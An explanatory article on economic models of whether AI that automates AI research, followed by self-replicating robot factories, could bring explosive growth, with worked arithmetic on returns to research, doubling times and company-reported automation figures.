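# Can AI that automates AI research produce rapid economic growth? Robots that build robots, a pause before full automation, and taxes that limit growth

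## Why a fixed workforce limits growth, and what changes when labour can be manufactured

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. In rich countries, output per person has grown at a fairly steady 2% or so a year since the Industrial Revolution, which doubles it about every 35 years. Such steady growth is historically unusual, since the world economy grew far more slowly before industrialisation and then sped up.

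Some economists and AI researchers argue that artificial intelligence could bring another break of that size, or a larger one. In their account, AI systems first take over designing, coding and testing new AI systems (AI research automation). This might start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. The improved systems then take over most other mental work, and the machines they control take over physical work, until machines can do every task that production needs (full automation). Robots could then build more robots without human labour, and physical output could grow faster and faster, which proponents call an industrial explosion.

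Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Most economists expect a few percentage points of growth at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the same subject. Whether growth on Binder's scale is possible, whether it is likely, and whether anyone would be justified in slowing it are separate questions, so someone could well think it possible but unlikely.

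### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 85% | 1.1 years | 470 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 300% | 6 months | about 1 million |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years when growth is slow, but not when it is fast. At 100% a year, it gives 0.7 years, but output takes one year to double. The shortcut assumes continuous compounding, in which machines built in January already add to output in February. Some growth models use continuous rates, and a continuous rate of 1 per year means output doubles in a little over eight months.

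### Machines without workers

The standard way to see why rich economies do not grow like this is a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a measures how much output responds to capital. Economists usually set a at about one third, because owners of capital have long received about a third of income.

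If the workforce stays fixed, doubling the number of machines raises output by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines. Each additional machine adds less because the workers already have tools and fewer of them are available to run it.

As machines accumulate, replacing worn-out ones takes up a growing share of savings. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with machines worth 300, saves 24% of its output for new machines, and loses 5% of its machines to wear. It adds 24 and loses 15, so its stock of machines grows by 3% a year. Once the stock has doubled to 600, output has risen only to 126. Saving now adds about 30 and wear removes 30, so growth stops unless the technology improves or the workforce grows.

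Now let machines supply the labour as well. Doubling the machines doubles both inputs, so output doubles too, to 200. Saving adds 48, wear removes 30, and the stock still grows by 3% a year, as it will after the next doubling and the one after that. So labour that factories can make removes the ceiling on growth, but it does not by itself make growth fast. In Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek that they revised in 2025, the speed comes from a short formula:

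growth rate of the machine stock = s × m − d

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, d is the share of machines that wears out each year, and m is how many machines a machine can build per year. (They write A for this last quantity.) In the example m is one third. With 35% saved and 5% wear, yearly doubling needs m = 3, nine times as high. Much of the dispute over an industrial explosion comes down to how high m could go.

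In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research institute Epoch AI, modelled an economy that has no technological progress and invests its savings in AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth in the model exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is in line with Western history.

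That result depends on software matching the brain's efficiency and on a $15,000 cost that covers computing hardware and electricity but no robot body. If a body brought the total to $50,000, the same formula would require a saving rate of about 46%. The calculation is therefore much better evidence about office work than about construction work.

### Ideas, the other source of growth

Machines alone cannot sustain growth in the standard models, which attribute the past two centuries of it to increases in A, the stock of ideas. Unlike a machine, one design can serve any number of factories at once. Adding a second identical factory and workforce doubles output, and if the design also becomes twice as good, output quadruples.

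Most of this progress has raised workers' productivity, at about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek argue that output depends on the scarcer input, and people are scarcer than machines, so inventions that make human labour more productive tend to be the most profitable. Full automation would reverse this incentive, and inventors would gain more by raising m. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

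Ideas also get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 estimates much of this literature uses, found that a 1% larger research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about a third of one percent. As long as research needs people, technological progress therefore eventually stops if the population stops growing. This constraint weakens when output can be spent on machines that do research. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by b% directly and by a further 0.32% through the extra research it funds. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that growth accelerates whenever the two add up to more than 1%, so b only has to exceed 0.68. With full replication b is 1, so growth could still accelerate even if conditions were considerably worse than the simple model assumes.

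### How easily machines replace workers

The production function above fixes in advance how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. Factory-made and handmade goods have a high elasticity, because people shifted their spending towards factory-made goods when industry made them plentiful.

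The value 1 is the dividing line. The table shows the effect of multiplying the machines in an economy where machines account for a third of output and the human workforce is fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2 times the machines | Output with 1,000 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 1.26 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 126 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.33 | 334 |

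The first doubling of machines raises output by a similar amount in each case. After a thousandfold increase, an economy with an elasticity of substitution below 1 has hit a ceiling on output that more machines can't raise, while one where machines are perfect substitutes for workers roughly doubles its output each time the number of machines doubles again.

Relying on a review of the estimates, Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at no more than 1. They mainly ask whether AI will push it above 1, and they think this wouldn't require a sudden breakthrough. If machines that can do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. They make this argument about the very long run and give no date.

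### Three kinds of automation

Discussions of explosive growth often merge three developments that could come years apart, or fail to follow one another at all.

Automating AI research is the narrowest kind of automation. It might produce far better software while people still drive the lorries and lay the pipes. In Trammell and Korinek's baseline model, with Bloom's estimate, automating research alone raises long-run growth only from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it. They add that research on software and chips may give much better returns than research in general, and that a temporary burst of progress could speed up the automation of everything else.

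The next step is automating mental work generally. At that point AI becomes AGI, meaning it can do the mental work humans do at a competitive cost. (Trammell and Korinek's definition requires the skill of a capable human and leaves out the cost.) Accounting, law and design would then no longer depend on the number of people, but construction, repair and care still would. In Jones and Tonetti's model, such remaining tasks make the acceleration "remarkably slow".

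Automating physical work is the last step, and it completes the loop in which machines make machines. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this step will come later than the automation of office work and move more slowly. Office work leaves behind documents and recordings to learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Forethought also expects robots to improve more slowly than AI chips, which double their computation per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms, which double in efficiency in a year or less.

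### Faster growth and accelerating growth

"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature. Erdil and Besiroglu mean growth about ten times as fast as rich countries have today, and they count a year as explosive if world output exceeds 130% of its previous maximum. An economy could meet that test by growing at a constant rate just over 30% for decades. Others mean growth whose rate keeps rising.

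Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of the review for readers outside economics, sort the possible long-run effects of AI into four groups:

- a lower growth rate;
- a permanently higher one, as after the Industrial Revolution;
- a rate that rises without limit (a "Type I growth explosion");
- a rate that rises so quickly that output becomes infinite at a finite date (a "Type II growth explosion").

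Growth is hyperbolic if, for example, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. That is physically impossible, but an economy might follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or some other limit holds it back.

Their 2025 revision connects these outcomes to what AI automates.

| What AI automates | Long-run growth in the models |
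|---|---|
| Production of goods | Rate keeps rising (Type I) |
| Production, with natural resources a fixed share of costs | Permanently higher rate |
| Research only | Anything from an uncertain effect to Type II, depending on how research responds to more effort |
| Production and research | Type II in nearly all cases |

The second row still allows fast growth. Natural resources receive under 5% of income, and at a 5% share the long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times today, so progress of 1% a year would mean growth of 20% a year. The lower-growth outcome can arise if AI lets competitors overtake each invention so quickly that inventing is no longer profitable.

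These results describe what follows if machines become good enough substitutes for workers, and Trammell and Korinek don't estimate how likely that is. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against confidence in that figure because it applies the models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Current data offer little support for such growth. Trammell and Korinek note in their 2025 revision that growth is not rising and that capital's share of income has changed only modestly. They add that the theory of a sudden take-off predicts almost no advance warning in such figures, so the lack of warning is weak evidence against the theory. This also makes the theory hard to test in advance.

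### Physical output and GDP

Robots that double every year double the quantity of goods produced, but gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods at market prices, need not double. Real GDP growth, which corrects for inflation, is the average growth of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. If manufactured goods account for 20% of spending and double each year while everything else grows by 1%, real GDP grows by about 21%. But if manufactured goods become so cheap that they account for only 2% of spending, the same doubling raises real GDP by about 3%.

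Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, extends the point with an economy that produces only food, growing at 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet, whose supply grows at 1%. People who have plenty to eat spend more and more on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1%, although everyone is better off than without the invention. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, a preliminary set of slides, likewise call GDP growth potentially "hugely misleading" about living standards. These arguments don't make fast GDP growth unlikely, but they do mean that GDP could grow slowly while factories double every year, so a forecast of GDP growth is a poor test of a forecast of factory growth, and vice versa.

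### Where a tax or a cap acts

A policy meant to slow this growth acts on s, m or d in the formula s × m − d. In the economy that saves 35%, loses 5% to wear and has m = 3, the number of machines doubles every year. A tax that doubles the price of a new machine halves the number that each unit of saving buys. If people save as much as before and the government does not spend the proceeds on machines, growth falls to 47.5% a year, and the number of machines takes about 21 months to double. A cap on new machines limits growth directly, however much investors would pay for more.

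## AI that does AI research: when the loop speeds up and when it fades

Automated AI research could reinforce itself without any robots. Suppose a company owns a fixed number of chips, and some of them run AI systems that do research. These systems look for ways to do the same work with fewer calculations, such as a better training method or a more efficient way to run a finished model. When they find one, each system needs less computation, so the same chips can run more of them to look for the next improvement.

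As in other fields, though, researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data. The remaining problems are harder, so the loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

### Returns to research

Economists compare the two with a number r, the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the research done on the problem so far, and efficiency is the amount of research AI systems do per chip.

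Suppose r is 1 and researchers have done 100 units of research. Another 100 units double efficiency. The next doubling takes 200 units, twice as much work, but the chips now run twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time as before. For other values of r, the work needed for each doubling of efficiency is 2^(1/r) times the work needed for the previous one, while the workforce still doubles. This gives a simple rule:

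time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |

At r = 0.8 the loop fades, but at r = 1.25 growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Tadepalli calls such an acceleration without additional chips or human researchers a software intelligence explosion.

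Software progress can accelerate on its own only if r is above 1, but it could still be very fast below that threshold if the company keeps buying chips. For example, if AI does all the research, r is 0.8, and the number of chips doubles every year, efficiency eventually doubles four times a year.

The rule also assumes that twice as many researchers always do twice as much useful research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes a similar assumption in standard growth models, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The article still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

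### Research in linked sectors

A loop too weak to accelerate on its own may accelerate when combined with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The model also has an economic channel, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic channels together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

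In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the combined strength of the loops from a grid. The grid has a row and a column for everything that builds up over time, such as software efficiency and the stock of chips. Each entry is how many percent faster the row's item builds up when the column's item is 1% larger. The grid's largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength, and growth accelerates if it is greater than 1.

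In an illustrative example with two sectors, a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in that sector by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. On its own, each sector's growth slows down, because 0.7 is less than 1. When both sectors improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, or Type II growth explosion, within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when, or whether, that will happen.

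The result also depends on how easily abundant work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column in which Davidson and colleagues explain the model, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks automated. This figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do, so output has no ceiling. Davidson and colleagues think human tasks do limit output. In that case, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the growth caused by AI trails off. They argue that AI can offset this drag if it automates new tasks fast enough.

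### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, tries to estimate whether AI is taking over new tasks in AI research fast enough. He argues that the simple version of the loop treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace any strong one. That version implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

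He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research a chip delivers on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as efficiency.

Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains are enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited chips raise research output to only about 6 times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the ceiling is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. So an explosion requires returns to research above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

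Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computation. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, based on how long METR's 96 test tasks took people. This puts the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold. The estimate assumes that the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests resembles the mix in real AI research.

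The returns for efficiency are much closer to the line. Tadepalli estimates that AI models need about 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance, while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07. He compares this figure with estimates of r that other researchers have drawn from the history of software in several fields:

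| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times |
| AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 times |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times |

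The last column applies the rule above to the central estimates. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for his inputs, and in 49% of them both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and come from a period when people still did most of the research. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the draws. Estimates of efficiency progress differ widely. One, based on the falling price of open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, implies that the computation needed falls 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies a gain of about 9% a year. He calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an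 explosion occurs.

What counts as research input matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues count chips as well as staff, and assume the total roughly triples each year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency estimate by that faster growth lowers r from 1.07 to 0.84.

His model also leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Some of their estimates imply that chips and researchers are good substitutes, while others imply that they are useful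 only in fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

These models rely on history, but AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their own systems do. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted its work on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In its September 2026 post on the results, Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own AI models produced the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings task by task.

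OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This too is the company's own measurement, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents was close to zero in February and about $600 in late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000.

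Such spending is a sign that researchers find the agents useful, but it also makes the loop harder to measure. Some of any speed-up comes from using more chips to run agents, rather than from the agents getting more efficient. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is growing that much faster than before, efficiency also has to improve faster for r to stay the same.

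Researchers' own estimates of their gains vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for one of its models. They also cite Anthropic's report that each of its engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If writing code took up half of a project and became 8 times as fast, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up its work but that fully autonomous development of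 a successor is "not there yet".

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists writing in September 2026, use this kind of evidence to estimate how far the loop is from sustaining itself. When AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. Today it does much less than that, because people still do much of the work. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with no growth in chips or staff, therefore has three parts:

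r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from more efficient AI) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. Another 15% of efficiency therefore takes 15% more research effort, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive to supply the effort needed for the next one. From the gains engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised research productivity by only about 9% since coding agents came out.

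Taken at face value, the estimate means that each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by half, but the next doubling requires twice as much work. So if nobody added chips or staff, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't currently accelerating by itself, though they think AI's effect on research is getting stronger.

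The conclusion depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency improves 10-fold each year, counting every stage of development. If research input still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Another estimate they cite, 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to about 18%. In METR (2026), a short note on an earlier version of the paper, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

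The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others, especially those where results are easy to check. If two processes each use half of a system's computation, nearly eliminating the computation for one cuts the total by only about half. Some parts can also improve only so much. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

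### From better software to more goods

Even if the loop sustained itself, it might mainly produce AI that is good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI might become far better at improving its own code without becoming equally good at running a hospital or a building site. The loop would still continue, because it needs only the skills that improve AI.

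The available figures show little effect on the wider economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. These answers mostly describe AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026, so they are poor evidence about what a self-sustaining loop would do.

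Research outside software may also respond more slowly to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. It predicts the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other fields where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation. Progress would speed up less in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments.

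New designs then have to become goods, and people have to build and operate the machines that make those goods. Suppose mental and physical work each account for half of production costs, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. An unlimited supply of mental work would then only double output. Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation also assumes some automation outside software. AI could help supply physical work by directing workers and designing robots, but factories would still have to build those robots.

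## From AI-directed workers to robot factories: Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

The idea that machines could multiply like a workforce is older than today's AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled it in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers first take the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, wages fall and the economy grows ten or more times as fast.

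Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), that efficient solar panels in good locations repay the energy used to make them in under a year, so with advanced robots and AI the supply of solar power might eventually grow extremely fast. In 2023 he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed how quickly robots could double in number. A later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, starts from AI that can do everything the most productive humans can on the same energy supply. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked him why growth isn't already rising, and whether living things are a fair comparison for machines that copy themselves.

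In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of growth and give numerical estimates. Forethought published the paper in May 2025 as a "rough research note", and they warned that they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They assume that AI as good as top human experts is already cheap and abundant. In the first stage, this AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace those workers, and in the third, much smaller machines replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar add that people may choose to stop at any point. They discuss whether such growth is feasible, not whether it would be good.

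### Workers directed by AI

AI could improve physical work before anyone builds a good robot. An AI system could follow the work through the cameras and microphones on workers' phones and advise each person in real time. It could also use the recordings to redesign whole factories and coordinate many people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

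| Source of the gain | Factor | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Workers perform like the best | about 2 | US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour; within one firm, the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Firms are run like the best | about 3 | Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| Office workers move to manual work | about 2 | Davidson and Hadshar's own guess |

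The product is 12, which they round to 10. For firms, they count two standard deviations rather than three, because AI can improve planning quickly but can't quickly replace old equipment.

The first factor assumes that workers' productivity follows a bell curve. In the comments on Forethought's post, a reader relayed David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times more productive than the average, which would make the estimate too low. The third factor looks too high. Moving office workers into manual jobs doubles the manual workforce only where office workers make up half of all workers, and their share worldwide is much smaller.

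Multiplying the factors also assumes that output rises in proportion to labour, but the workers would still share the same machines. In the standard production function, with capital's share at one third, four times as much labour raises output only 2.5 times. Better management then brings the total gain to about 7.5 times, or 6 times if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.5. After these corrections, output would still be several times today's level, but a tenfold gain is near the top of the range.

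The gain also happens only once. If the gain took five years, output would grow by 58% a year and then level off, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Wages for manual work might rise in the meantime. Davidson and Hadshar concede that the extra productivity might take away some of workers' freedom.

### Robots that build robots

After that, more physical labour has to come from machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the tasks where they have the strongest advantage until robots are better at everything. A set of factories could together reproduce the whole set by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the first robots would probably be humanoid, since most equipment is built for human bodies.

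The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast it could double without human labour, both assuming today's physical technology.

In the first, they compare what factories produce in a year with the value of the buildings and machines inside them. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper prints "billions", evidently a mistake). If all of that output were new factories and machines, it would match the existing stock in about two years. Factories take time to build, but automated ones could run day and night, and AI might make the equipment two to four times as productive by controlling it better. They conclude that the number of robots could double in roughly a year or less.

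This assumes that all output goes into new machines. One author acknowledged in the comments that only about 20% of output is reinvested today, and that at this rate doublings would take five times as long. Wear makes the difference even larger. The table applies the formula s × m − d to Davidson and Hadshar's figures, with 5% of machines wearing out each year.

| Productivity gain from AI | Doubling time, all output reinvested | Doubling time, 20% reinvested |
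|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years | 15 years |
| 2 times | 1.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 4 times | 8 months | 2.4 years |

Investors would have good reason to save more than 20% if a machine repaid its cost within a year or so, but the estimate doesn't show how much more.

Manufacturers also buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, which need their own capital. Power stations and mines typically need more capital per dollar of output than factories do. When a critic raised raw materials, one of the authors replied that the calculation covers them implicitly, since some of the capital could be used for mining. That would be true of a ratio for the whole supply chain, but Davidson and Hadshar's ratio is for manufacturing alone. Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling uses data that also cover the other industries.

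The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock does three times as much, and expert control by AI doubles that, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of about $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too short. Keeping up that pace would require building new factories in weeks instead of one to two years, and recovering the cost of each factory in months instead of a decade. They judge that the penalties for moving this fast stop mattering at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise their estimate to between one and two years. Saving the cost of human engineers and managers might then halve it.

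They put less weight on this estimate than on the first, and it has another weakness. Manual work is worth $40,000 a year partly because workers are scarce. Millions of robots would drive that value down, so a robot's earnings would become a poor guide to how many new robots it can build.

The paper also gives inconsistent estimates of how long the first doublings take. The estimate is "on the order of a year" in the main text, but a few years in an appendix. The appendix notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years. Those industries could draw on a much larger economy for parts, workers and power. Robots could also do this at first, but not once they make up most of the economy.

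### How the doublings get shorter

If robots never improved, their number would grow at a constant rate. But manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. If a robot takes half as much effort to make, the same factories make twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time.

An experience curve measures how quickly costs fall as total production rises. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures from other industries.

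| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy, agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier, and ARK publishes no raw data. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure research spending instead of units produced, so using them for robots assumes that research doubles whenever the robot stock does. From this mixed evidence, they expect the robot stock to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

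Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and it takes three doublings to halve the doubling time.

| Doublings | Time for each | Years elapsed | Number of robots (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 |
| 10 to 12 | 6 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 |
| 13 to 15 | 3 weeks | 5.8 | 32,768 |

Growth on this path is hyperbolic, so infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, they would fit into two years, and if it halved after every five doublings, into ten. If the first doubling took five years rather than one, as it might with 20% of output reinvested, the six years would become thirty.

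Much of the discussion under the post was about whether a superintelligent AI would have a steeper experience curve than people do. A commenter argued that it would, because it needs fewer experiments to learn the same thing. One of the authors replied that an AI that learns ten times as much from each robot gets a one-time benefit, as if it had already built ten times as many, and then improves at the same pace as before. The commenter gave the example of ten-year-olds running a robot company with their parents' money, who might never produce a working robot rather than just lag behind Tesla by a factor of ten. The author accepted that people could plateau where a superintelligence would keep improving, and that its curve could look steeper for a while. A better learner would therefore shorten the path in the table, but neither of them could estimate by how much.

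### Why factories start later than software

Davidson and Hadshar expect all of this to begin after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. They point to the shortage of data on physical tasks, the greater variety of those tasks, and the time it takes to make copies of a robot. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, but the millionth good humanoid robot would come years after the first. A new factory also usually takes longer to build than a new AI model takes to train.

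Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to improve more slowly than AI because they estimate that robot efficiency will double every one to four years. They base this partly on figures from the bank Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that costs would fall by 15 to 20% a year and later found that they had recently fallen by 40%.

The later loop may still be the more reliable one. In a January 2026 podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that the returns to software research may be too low for the software loop to speed up, whereas robots that can build robots would multiply at a steady rate even if no one improved them. Any improvement would then make their growth accelerate, as long as materials and energy do not run short.

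### Smaller machines and living things

The third stage, which Davidson and Hadshar call nanotechnology, is the most speculative. It would use machines small enough to build structures almost atom by atom, an approach others call atomically precise manufacturing. Small things are generally faster to build, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in material more quickly. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and commenters disagreed about whether anyone could.

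Living things show that rapid copying is possible. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an industrial economy, so Davidson and Hadshar looked at animals with brains. A pair of fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rat populations can double in about six weeks. They infer from these examples that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, and call that an upper bound on the speed.

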